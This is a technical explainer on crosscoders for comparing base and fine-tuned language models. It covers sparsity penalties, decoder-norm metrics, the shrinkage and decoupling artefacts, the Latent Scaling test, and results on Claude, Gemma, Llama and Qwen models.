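$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^A_{\mathrm{enc}} h^A + W^B_{\mathrm{enc}} h^B + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right).$$

Each model has its own encoder matrix, so the two models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions. The result $z$ holds one activation per latent and doesn't show which model made a latent fire. Some later crosscoders, including the one in *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), average the two models' contributions instead of adding them. This doesn't change what the encoder can compute, since training can double the weights.

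Two decoders then turn the same $z$ into two reconstructions:

$$\hat h^A = b^A_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d^A_i, \qquad \hat h^B = b^B_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d^B_i.$$

Latent $i$ has two decoder vectors, $d^A_i$ and $d^B_i$. If only model A represents the latent's concept, $d^B_i$ does not help reconstruct model B's activation and should shrink towards zero. If both models represent it, both vectors should have substantial length.

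Apart from its sparsity penalty, a crosscoder is the same as an ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end into one long vector.

### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

The full loss of an L1 crosscoder, averaged over tokens, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^A - \hat h^A \rVert^2 + \lVert h^B - \hat h^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \left( \lVert d^A_i \rVert + \lVert d^B_i \rVert \right).$$

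The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the L1 penalty, which has strength $\lambda$ and multiplies each latent's activation by the summed lengths of its decoder vectors.

SAEs usually fix their decoder vectors at length one, but a crosscoder can't, because the researcher wants to compare the lengths. Multiplying $z_i$ by these lengths in the penalty keeps training from lowering the penalty by rescaling, since halving $z_i$ and doubling both decoder vectors leaves the product unchanged.

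An SAE on the joined activations would treat the two decoder vectors as one long vector and use its length, $\sqrt{\lVert d^A_i \rVert^2 + \lVert d^B_i \rVert^2}$, in the penalty instead of the sum of their lengths. The choice matters most when one of the vectors is short. Suppose the first has length 1 and the second has length $e$. The second vector adds $e$ to the sum, but it adds only $\sqrt{1+e^2} - 1$, or about $e^2/2$ when $e$ is small, to the length of the joined vector.

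| Length of the second vector | Added cost under the sum | Added cost under the root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.118 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

If the penalty is the square root of the summed squared lengths, a short second vector adds almost nothing to it, so there is little pressure in training to remove that vector. If the penalty is the sum of the lengths, shortening the vector by a given amount always lowers the penalty by the same amount, all the way down to zero.

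Whether the vector actually reaches zero depends on how much it helps the reconstruction. Suppose the latent fires with activation $z$ on some token, and model B's activation contains the concept with strength $c$. If the second decoder vector points the right way and has length $e$, the part of the loss that depends on $e$ is

$$(c - ze)^2 + \lambda z e.$$

Under the sum, increasing $e$ slightly from 0 lowers the error at the rate $2cz$ and raises the penalty at the rate $\lambda z$. This lowers the total loss only if $c$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. Otherwise, the best length is exactly zero. Under the root, the penalty has zero slope at $e = 0$, so any positive $c$ gives a vector of nonzero length. For example, with $z = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$, the best length is 0 under the sum and about 0.16 under the root.

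Experiments support this argument. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that adding the lengths produces latents that are exclusive to one model, while taking a single length over both models does not. But a latent can appear exclusive to one model even when both models have the concept. In the example, the concept was present in model B with strength 0.2, and its decoder vector there still went to zero.

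Lindsey and colleagues also used the sum because it makes the loss comparable to that of separate SAEs. A latent with a decoder vector of length 1 in each model adds 2 to the sparsity penalty per unit of activation, the same as one such latent in each of two SAEs. With the root, it would add only 1.41. They also say that the root gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, so it may be the better choice for anyone who doesn't need exclusive latents.

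A BatchTopK crosscoder has no such penalty. It selects latents by their activation multiplied by the summed lengths of their decoder vectors.

### Training and checking the dictionary

In the code by Kissane and colleagues, every decoder vector starts with a length of 0.08 and a random direction, drawn separately for each model. Each latent therefore starts evenly split between the models, with its two vectors nearly perpendicular, and any exclusivity or alignment that appears later comes from training. Minder and colleagues instead used the same initial crosscoder weights for both models, so their latents started out aligned. They found that the initial length was crucial for convergence, and used 0.05 for their L1 crosscoder and 1.0 for their BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B.

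Kissane and colleagues raise the penalty strength gradually from zero over the first 5 per cent of training, so that latents have some time to become useful before the penalty pushes them at full strength to be inactive. The learning rate falls to zero over the last fifth of training. Small models don't need much hardware. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues estimate that collecting activations takes eight hours per model on one H100 GPU and that training a crosscoder takes ten hours on an A100.

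Researchers should check how well the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations separately before comparing decoder vectors. If it reconstructs model B poorly, a concept may seem missing from B only because the crosscoder failed to capture it there. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which compares base models with aligned versions, accepts a crosscoder configuration only if the FVE is above 0.75 and L0 is at most 250 for both models.

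In an L1 crosscoder, a dead latent, meaning one that never fires, receives no training signal, so its decoder vectors keep roughly the equal lengths they started with. It would count as shared although it represents nothing. Minder and colleagues exclude dead latents from their analyses.

### Reading the decoder lengths

Take a single active latent with activation 2 and decoder vectors $d^A = (1, 0)$ and $d^B = (0.5, 0)$, and let the decoder biases be zero. The reconstructions are

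$$\hat h^A = 2 \times (1, 0) = (2, 0), \qquad \hat h^B = 2 \times (0.5, 0) = (1, 0).$$

The penalty is $2 \times (1 + 0.5) = 3$, before multiplication by $\lambda$. The latent contributes to both models but twice as strongly to A. The relative decoder norm expresses this as a number between 0 and 1, and two formulas for it are in use. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the lengths by the larger one:

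$$R_{\max} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^A \rVert - \lVert d^B \rVert}{\max(\lVert d^A \rVert, \lVert d^B \rVert)}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{0.5}{1}\right) = 0.75.$$

Kissane and colleagues use model A's share of the summed lengths, as do Kassem and colleagues and Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*:

$$R_{\mathrm{sum}} = \frac{\lVert d^A \rVert}{\lVert d^A \rVert + \lVert d^B \rVert} = \frac{1}{1.5} \approx 0.67.$$

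Both formulas give 1 for a latent exclusive to A, 0 for one exclusive to B and 0.5 for an even split. They rank latents in the same order because both depend only on the ratio of the two lengths. But they give different values between those three points, so a threshold chosen for one formula corresponds to a different value in the other. The table shows equivalent values for latents that lean towards A and lists the cut-offs that several studies use.

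| Shorter length ÷ longer length | $R_{\max}$ | $R_{\mathrm{sum}}$ | Used as a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 | edge of "shared", Minder and colleagues |
| 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.70 | edge of "shared", Kissane and colleagues |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.83 | start of "exclusive", Minder and colleagues |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 | start of "exclusive", Mishra-Sharma and colleagues |
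| 0 | 1 | 1 | |

Minder and colleagues call a latent exclusive if its shorter decoder vector is at most a fifth as long as the other. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, whom Jiralerspong and Bricken credit with the share formula, set the limit at about a nineteenth. A latent with a length ratio of 0.15 would therefore be exclusive only under the first limit. The latent in the worked example, with a ratio of 0.5, counts as shared under the limits of Kissane and colleagues, but Minder and colleagues would leave it unclassified. Papers also differ in which model they place at 1, with Minder and colleagues choosing the chat model and Kassem and colleagues the base model.

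Cut-offs don't carry over between types of crosscoder either. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and selected the 500 latents that leaned furthest towards each model. Llama's share of the summed vector lengths averaged 0.89 for the Llama-leaning latents and 0.17 for the Qwen-leaning ones. With cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.05, at least half of even these latents would not count as exclusive. This is expected because a BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty that pushes short vectors to zero.

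Some researchers therefore avoid fixed cut-offs. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* sets new thresholds for each crosscoder by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the values. Kassem and colleagues rank the latents and examine the three most extreme ones. A ranking always produces candidates, even when the two models hardly differ, so it needs a later test of what those latents do.

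The whole histogram can also shift if one model has larger activations. Minder and colleagues saw this with Gemma 2 2B, where the chat model's larger activations moved the peak of shared latents towards the chat side. If one model's activations were uniformly 25 per cent larger, a concept that both models represent the same way would have a length ratio of 0.8, which is at the edge of the range Minder and colleagues count as shared. Scaling each model's activations separately removes a uniform shift, but it doesn't correct size changes that affect only some features, and it hides the overall increase in activation size from fine-tuning.

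Lindsey and colleagues also built crosscoders to compare the layers of a single model, with an encoder and a decoder per layer rather than per model. *fmxcoders* reports that decoder lengths in such crosscoders are spread evenly across the layers, even though only one or two layers, on average, effectively drive each latent.

### Reading the angle between the decoder vectors

The relative decoder norm compares how long the two vectors are but ignores where they point. For that, researchers use the cosine similarity between a latent's two decoder vectors:

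$$\cos_i = \frac{d^A_i \cdot d^B_i}{\lVert d^A_i \rVert\, \lVert d^B_i \rVert}.$$

In the worked example the cosine is 1, because both vectors point in the same direction along the first axis. The cosine would be 0 if $d^B$ were $(0, 0.5)$ and −1 if $d^B$ were $(-0.5, 0)$. The relative norm would be the same in all three cases.

The cosine is useful only if both vectors have substantial length and the two models share a coordinate system. If training has shrunk a vector almost to nothing, its direction is mostly noise. A base model and its fine-tuned version largely share a coordinate system, but separately pretrained models do not.

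Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found that nearly all shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors. They took this as a sign that these latents represent the same concept and serve the same function in both models. For a few thousand shared latents, however, the correlation between the two decoder vectors was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts from the base model in a new way, but they did not investigate further.

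Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations, where they knew which features the two models shared. When they rotated the shared features further in one model relative to the other, the cosines fell, as the explanation predicts. In real models, they observed that shared latents with low cosines often responded to a single token in a specific context. A change in how the model uses one word is plausible, and it is easier to check than a change in a broad concept.

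A low cosine can also have other explanations. One latent could combine a concept in model A with a different concept in model B if the two usually occur together, because the encoder only has to make the latent fire at the right times. The cosine would then be low even though neither model had changed how it uses either concept. A latent that fires very rarely may also have poorly trained vectors, which would still be nearly perpendicular if they started from separate random directions.

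The training method also affects the cosines. Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same layer of the same two Gemma models, using the same text. In the L1 crosscoder, 90 per cent of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9, compared with 61 per cent in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Since the models were the same for both crosscoders, a low cosine can't always mean that fine-tuning changed how the model uses a concept. A more direct test is to steer each model with its own decoder vector and see whether the outputs change in the same way.

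### The first experiment, on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues published the first crosscoder comparison of two models in October 2024, as preliminary work of the kind shared in a lab meeting. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and the base model it was fine-tuned from. They wanted to know whether the latents would separate into those shared by both models and those that fine-tuning had added or removed.

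The relative decoder norms fell into three clear groups, with a large peak in the middle and a small one at each end. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, which together made up about 1 per cent of the dictionary. This is consistent with the hope that fine-tuning changes little, although a reviewer would still have a long list of eight to ten thousand latents to check.

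Some of the exclusive latents were interpretable. Several of the base model's fired on human-assistant conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, such as dialogues with a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand and reported that most exclusive latents were not readily interpretable. They had more success starting from a token of interest and inspecting the latents active on it, which often included clearly interpretable ones.

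Decoder length was the only evidence that these latents belonged to one model. The penalty is designed to push short decoder vectors to zero, which would by itself produce some separation between the three groups, even though the separation looked like a discovery about Claude. The experiment didn't check whether the supposedly missing concepts were absent from the other model's activations.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that when fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total computation, a crosscoder works better than applying the base model's SAE to the fine-tuned model, presumably because the model then has more opportunity to form new concepts.

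### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Outside researchers couldn't check the Claude result because Anthropic had not released the models' weights. Later the same month, Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and published both the crosscoder and the code. Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on the residual stream at the middle layer, with a penalty strength of 2. The training text was 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations. They chose the settings from experience with SAEs and did not tune them systematically.

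On average, 81 latents were active per token, and the crosscoder explained about 78 per cent of the variance in each model's activations. When Kissane and colleagues replaced either model's activations with the reconstructions, the model kept about 95 per cent of its predictive performance, on a scale where setting the activations to zero counts as 0 per cent.

The main results held up. The latents again formed three groups, and the great majority of shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, though a few had low or negative cosines. The numbers of exclusive latents were less balanced than in Claude, with roughly 225 exclusive to the chat model and 60 to the base model. These numbers depend on the definition, even for a single trained crosscoder. Minder and colleagues later applied their own formula and cut-offs to the same crosscoder and counted 265 chat-exclusive latents, 98 base-exclusive,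 14,652 shared and 1,369 that fit none of the categories.

The number of latents exclusive to the chat model varies much more between crosscoders. Minder and colleagues trained a larger L1 crosscoder on the same layer of the same two models and found about twelve times as many.

| L1 crosscoder | Latents | Exclusive to the fine-tuned model | Exclusive to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) |
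| Gemma 2 2B, Kissane and colleagues | 16,384 | 265 (1.6%) | 98 (0.6%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues | 73,728 | 3,176 (4.3%) | 1,437 (1.9%) |

The size of the dictionary explains only part of the gap, because the proportion rose as well. The conversation format may explain some of the rest. Gemma's chat model expects special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. Kissane and colleagues left these tokens out because they often disrupted the base model, and labelled the speakers with plain words instead. Minder and colleagues kept them, and many of the chat-exclusive latents they found fired mainly on those tokens. The number of exclusive latents therefore depends on the training text and the dictionary as well as the two models.

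Kissane and colleagues examined only a few latents closely. One shared latent fired at the end of abbreviations in brackets and made a closing bracket more likely in both models. A latent exclusive to the chat model fired at the end of a user's instruction, often just before the answer. Another, exclusive to the base model, seemed to fire when the assistant began to answer. These two exclusive latents respond to almost the same moment in a conversation, so the crosscoder may have split one concept that both models represent into two latents.

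## Why shared concepts can look exclusive to one model

An exclusive latent is supposed to mark a concept that one model has and the other lacks. Minder and colleagues came to doubt this after training an L1 crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It produced thousands of latents exclusive to the chat model, but *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that most of them looked like noise rather than meaningful concepts. The group traced the problem to two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive, and developed a test that detects both.

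### Complete Shrinkage

If a concept is weak in one model, the L1 penalty can shrink the concept's decoder vector for that model to zero, which was the best length in the earlier example. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

The part of the loss that depends on the vector's length $e$ was $(c - ze)^2 + \lambda z e$, where $z$ is the latent's activation and $c$ is the strength of the concept in model B. Writing $c = az$, so that a vector of length $a$ would reconstruct the concept perfectly, gives a best length of

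$$e^* = \max\left(0,\; a - \frac{\lambda}{2z}\right).$$

The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from a long vector as from a short one. With $z = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, this amount is 0.2. The table shows the effect on a concept with strength 1 in model A, where the learned length is 0.8, and various strengths in model B. The relative decoder norm is $R_{\max}$, the version Minder and colleagues use.

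| True strength in B | Learned length in B | Relative norm from true strengths | Relative norm from learned lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.925 | 1 |

At a strength of 0.15, the vector in model B disappears, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that B lacks the concept. At a strength of 0.3, the vector survives, but the relative norm rises from 0.85 to 0.94. Minder and colleagues call a latent exclusive above 0.9, so the shared concept would still be mislabeled.

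Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, had derived the same result for ordinary SAEs, where the penalty lowers activations instead of decoder lengths. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, the reconstructions were on average less than 90 per cent as long as the original activations in every layer but the last. They then froze the encoder and gave each latent a scaling factor, which they trained without the penalty. Rescaling alone repaired 16 per cent of the damage that the reconstructions did to the model's predictions. They found that shrinkage mainly affected features with frequent, weak activations, although in theory it should not depend on how often a feature fires.

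Losing a weak feature makes an SAE's reconstruction slightly worse, but when a crosscoder loses the feature in only one of the two models, the loss looks like a difference between them.

### Latent Decoupling

A concept can also look exclusive when both models represent it at full strength. The crosscoder could use one shared latent whose decoder vectors both have length 1, or two latents that fire together, one with decoder lengths 1 and 0 and the other with 0 and 1. Both solutions give the same reconstructions and the same L1 penalty, because the penalty adds up the same two lengths in each case.

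| | One shared latent | Two one-sided latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | $z(1+1) = 2z$ | $z(1+0) + z(0+1) = 2z$ |
| Places used under BatchTopK | 1 | 2 |
| Score in the BatchTopK selection | $2z$ | $z$ each |

Minder and colleagues call this Latent Decoupling. Merging the pair into one shared latent doesn't lower an L1 crosscoder's loss. If the concept is active at slightly different times in the two models, the pair fits the data better, since a shared latent has only one activation for both models. Each pair also adds one exclusive latent for each model, which may contribute to the near-equal numbers in Claude 3 Sonnet. The counterpart may be several latents whose base-model vectors add up to the same direction.

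A BatchTopK crosscoder can keep only a limited number of latents, and the pair uses two places where a shared latent would use one. Each latent in the pair also scores half as much in the selection as the shared latent would.

Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma by comparing the chat decoder vectors of chat-exclusive latents with the base decoder vectors of base-exclusive latents. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For each pair, they took the tokens on which at least one latent fired strongly and measured how often the other barely fired. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, and in some pairs they almost never fired together.

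If the two latents in a pair fire together, they probably represent one concept that the crosscoder has duplicated. If they fire in different contexts, the two models may share a direction but really differ in when they use it. In either case, the chat model has not gained a new direction. But 109 pairs can account for at most 3.4 per cent of the 3,176 chat-exclusive latents. If decoupling is more common than that, the rest must involve combinations of latents or less closely aligned counterparts.

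### Latent Scaling

Decoder lengths can't reveal either problem, so Minder and colleagues examined the activations instead. Their test, Latent Scaling, builds on the scaling factors of Wright and Sharkey and measures how much of a latent's contribution is present in each model.

The test takes a chat-exclusive latent $j$ with activation $z_t$ on token $t$ and chat decoder vector $d$. For each token, the researcher chooses a target vector $y_t$ and finds the multiple of the latent's contribution that comes closest to the targets overall:

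$$\min_\beta \sum_t \lVert \beta z_t d - y_t \rVert^2.$$

This is a least-squares problem with a single unknown. Expanding the square gives $\beta^2 \lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_t z_t^2 - 2\beta \sum_t z_t\,(d \cdot y_t)$ plus a constant, which is smallest at

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_t z_t\,(d \cdot y_t)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_t z_t^2}.$$

No training is necessary, and tokens on which the latent is silent don't affect the result. The researcher computes $\beta$ once with targets from the base model and once with targets from the chat model, using the same $d$ both times, and divides:

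$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means the base model has almost nothing along this direction when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means both models have about the same amount. Dumas and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which the targets are the models' whole activations. Minder and colleagues use two other sets of targets to tell the two problems apart.

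For the error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$, the target is the part of each model's activation that all the other latents leave unexplained:

$$y_t^m = h_t^m - b_{\mathrm{dec}}^m - \sum_{k \neq j} z_{k,t}\, d_k^m,$$

where $m$ is the base or the chat model. If Complete Shrinkage has removed the latent's base vector, the concept will still be in the base model's unexplained part, and $\nu^\varepsilon$ will be high.

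The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ uses each model's full reconstruction $\hat h_t^m$ as its target. If other latents already reconstruct the concept in the base model, as in Latent Decoupling, $\nu^r$ will be high.

The shrinkage example shows how the ratios behave. The concept has strength 1 in the chat model, the latent's learned length there is 0.8, and no other features interfere.

| Concept in the base model | Error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ | Reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ |
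|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 0 |
| Strength 0.15, vector shrunk to 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Strength 0.3, vector shrunk to 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.125 |
| Strength 1, rebuilt by a base-exclusive latent | 0.2 | 1 |

In the first three rows, the error ratio recovers the true relative strength of the concept, which the decoder lengths had distorted. In the last row, the error ratio is 0.2 because the base-exclusive latent has shrunk from 1 to 0.8, leaving a fifth of the concept unexplained.

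Minder and colleagues call a chat-exclusive latent chat-specific if $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ is below 0.5. They expect even truly chat-specific latents to have reconstruction ratios above zero, because other latents' vectors partly overlap with theirs. They also computed both ratios for a sample of shared latents, to see what values to expect when a concept is present in both models.

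A latent can pass these thresholds even if the base model represents the concept at 15 per cent of the chat model's strength, so "chat-specific" means largely, not completely, absent from the base model. The test also measures only along the chat model's decoder vector. If the base model represents the same concept in a different direction, both ratios can be near zero. Latent Scaling therefore suits a model and its fine-tuned version but can't compare separately pretrained models without a map between them.

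### L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained their two Gemma crosscoders at layer 13 on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chat data. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The BatchTopK crosscoder reconstructed the activations slightly better, with an FVE of 0.88 on held-out text compared with 0.84 for the L1 crosscoder. The two crosscoders led to very different conclusions about what chat-tuning had changed.

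| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-exclusive latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-exclusive latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-exclusive latents with a scaling ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

Two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-exclusive latents were clearly present in the base model. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped substantially with those of shared latents, which suggests decoupling, and their error ratios reached about 0.5, which suggests shrinkage. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-exclusive latents had error ratios close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios didn't overlap with those of shared latents.

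The BatchTopK crosscoder could have achieved its low error rate by labelling fewer latents chat-exclusive. To rule this out, Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 chat-exclusive L1 latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents whose relative norms most favoured the chat model. At every threshold they tried, the BatchTopK crosscoder had more latents with both ratios below the threshold. It had 301 at a threshold of 0.2, against 13 for the L1 crosscoder, and 979 against 201 at 0.4. The 301 latents are more than twice the 134 that the BatchTopK crosscoder labels chat-exclusive, so the usual cut-off for the relative norm excludes many latents with both ratios below 0.2.

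In the BatchTopK crosscoder, decoder lengths are a reasonable guide to which latents are chat-specific, because the relative norm largely agrees with the scaling ratios. Its absolute correlation was 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio. Decoder lengths are a poor guide in the L1 crosscoder. Of its 3,176 chat-exclusive latents, one that responds when a user's request needs reinterpreting ranked 3,143rd by relative norm, close to the edge of the category, but was among the most chat-specific by both ratios. Another had a higher relative norm, 0.96, but failed the test for chat-specificity, with a reconstruction ratio of 0.59. That latent was easy to interpret (it fired when a user asked for the model's opinion on war but not when the question was about flowers), so a clear label is not evidence that a concept is new.

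Across the whole set, however, false exclusives tended to be harder to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to distinguish new passages on which the latent fired from passages on similar topics on which it didn't. The descriptions worked much less well for the L1 crosscoder's latents with the highest ratios, but about equally well at all ratios for the BatchTopK crosscoder.

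In the L1 crosscoder, latents that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83), but the BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such pattern. This fits Wright and Sharkey's finding that shrinkage mainly affects features that fire often but weakly.

Minder and colleagues also applied the test to the L1 crosscoder that Connor Kissane's group had published for the same two models. Its chat-exclusive latents had even higher error ratios, so the problems aren't limited to one training run. Decoupling seemed to affect a minority of these latents, since 17.7 per cent had reconstruction ratios within the central 95 per cent of the range for shared latents.

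### Other models and other kinds of fine-tuning

The L1 crosscoder also produced many false exclusives in four other comparisons. Two are between base and chat versions of Llama models. One is between Gemma's chat model and Meditron3, a version fine-tuned on medical text. The last is between a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and Nvidia's Nemotron version of it, which went through prolonged reinforcement learning. The table counts a latent as a false exclusive if its ratio is above 0.6.

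| Comparison | L1: exclusive to the fine-tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to the fine-tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

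In the medical and reasoning comparisons, almost all the latents that the L1 crosscoder labelled as exclusive were labelled wrongly. Minder and colleagues report a false rate of 0 per cent for BatchTopK, but this is little evidence of its accuracy, because it labelled no latents as exclusive. It may still have found some medical differences that the norm cut-off excludes, since 13 of its latents had scaling ratios below 0.2. For the reasoning models, it had none below 0.2 and only two below 0.4. Either the reinforcement learning added very few new concepts or the crosscoder was not sensitive enough to find them.

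Later work has mostly followed the recommendation to use BatchTopK. Kassem and colleagues chose it to avoid shrinkage and decoupling, and Jiralerspong and Bricken also adopted it. Dumas and colleagues think other methods that directly limit the number of active latents would probably work similarly. BatchTopK still leaves some bias, because a shared latent helps reconstruct both models' activations but counts only once toward the limit on active latents.

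### Do the latents account for the chat model's behaviour?

Latent Scaling measures what is present in the activations, but a latent can be specific to the chat model and still have little effect on its answers. Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether adding latents to the base model's activations makes its output more like the chat model's.

They ran both models on the same conversation and took the base model's activation at layer 13. For a chosen set $S$ of latents, they added what those latents contribute in the chat model:

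$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

They then fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model and used the KL divergence to compare its next-token probabilities with those of the intact chat model. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Inserting the unaltered base activation gives the starting divergence, which a useful set of latents should reduce.

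The test used 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. The starting divergence was more than three times as large near the beginning of an answer as over the whole answer. This agrees with earlier work showing that base and chat models differ most in the first few tokens, where, for example, an answer might become a refusal. Minder and colleagues therefore report results for the first nine tokens separately, not counting the first token.

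The first test used all the latents. It replaced the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's and kept the base model's reconstruction error. This reduced the divergence by 59 per cent over full answers and by 78 per cent over the first nine tokens. The results were almost the same for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders, so both capture about the same amount of the behavioural difference.

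Decoder lengths are a better guide to which latents matter in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 most chat-leaning latents of each crosscoder, ranked them by relative decoder norm, and added the top and bottom halves separately. For BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50 per cent and the bottom half by 6 per cent. For L1, the two halves did about equally well over full answers, and the bottom half did better over the first nine tokens. When they ranked the L1 latents by their scaling ratios instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's.

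This is good evidence for Latent Scaling, because computing the ratios doesn't involve the model's output. It also means researchers can still use an existing L1 crosscoder if they rank its latents by scaling ratio instead of decoder length.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A final version of the patching test combined the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error to measure how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on information the crosscoder failed to capture. Over the first nine tokens, the error did less than half as well as the reconstruction, but over full answers it did slightly better, for both crosscoders.

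Dumas and colleagues put the reduction at about 60 per cent for each. The figures can total more than 100 per cent because the effects of two changes to an activation don't simply add up in the output. They show that, over a full answer, the part of the activation outside the dictionary accounts for at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part inside it. A crosscoder can have an FVE near 0.88 and still miss much of what a reviewer wants to find, because the difference between two similar models is a small part of their total variation.

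Dumas and colleagues therefore tried a diff-SAE, an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model's activation minus the base model's. Its reconstruction recovered 88 per cent of the divergence, while its error recovered only 30 per cent. A diff-SAE with 2,304 latents still recovered 82 per cent, so the advantage doesn't depend on a large dictionary. Latents with scaling ratios below 0.3 recovered 37 per cent in this small diff-SAE, compared with roughly 10 to 20 per cent in the crosscoder.

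Combining Latent Scaling with an SAE trained only on the chat model also yielded many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version.

### The chat-specific latents and the template tokens

Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-exclusive latents respond to properties of a request that a chatbot needs to detect. Minder and colleagues tested their interpretations of these latents with pairs of similar prompts. The activations in the table can be compared within a row but not between rows.

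| What the latent responds to | Prompt with a high activation | Prompt with a low activation |
|---|---|---|
| Information the model can't access | What is the current gold price? (52) | What determines the current gold price? (0) |
| False statements by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| Questions about the model's own experiences | When were you scared? (57) | When are people scared? (16) |
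| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |
| Requests for harmful instructions | How to build a bomb? (76) | A remark about disliking French people (0) |

Other latents fire on requests for a summary or rewrite, after jokes, or when a request lacks necessary information. Several concern different aspects of refusal. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes about groups of people, another on sensitive topics in general, and another only after the model has refused.

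To check that the refusal latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues steered the chat model while it processed the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful instructions, the model wrote that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, at five times the strength, it wrote a warning that stereotypes are harmful. Both times, it then discussed how to make cheese. The different responses suggest that the latents play different roles, although the test used only one prompt. Steering the chat model also can't show whether the base model lacks the concepts.

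In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40 per cent of the chat-exclusive latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, and 67 per cent have at least a third of their activations on these tokens. The latent that detects an earlier refusal is an extreme case, with 97 per cent of its activations on template tokens.

Minder and colleagues tested how much the template tokens matter by running the chat model with its own activations on those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the output as close to the chat model's normal output as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly closer. Much of the information that shapes an answer therefore seems to pass through these few fixed positions, perhaps because the model summarises the request there before answering.

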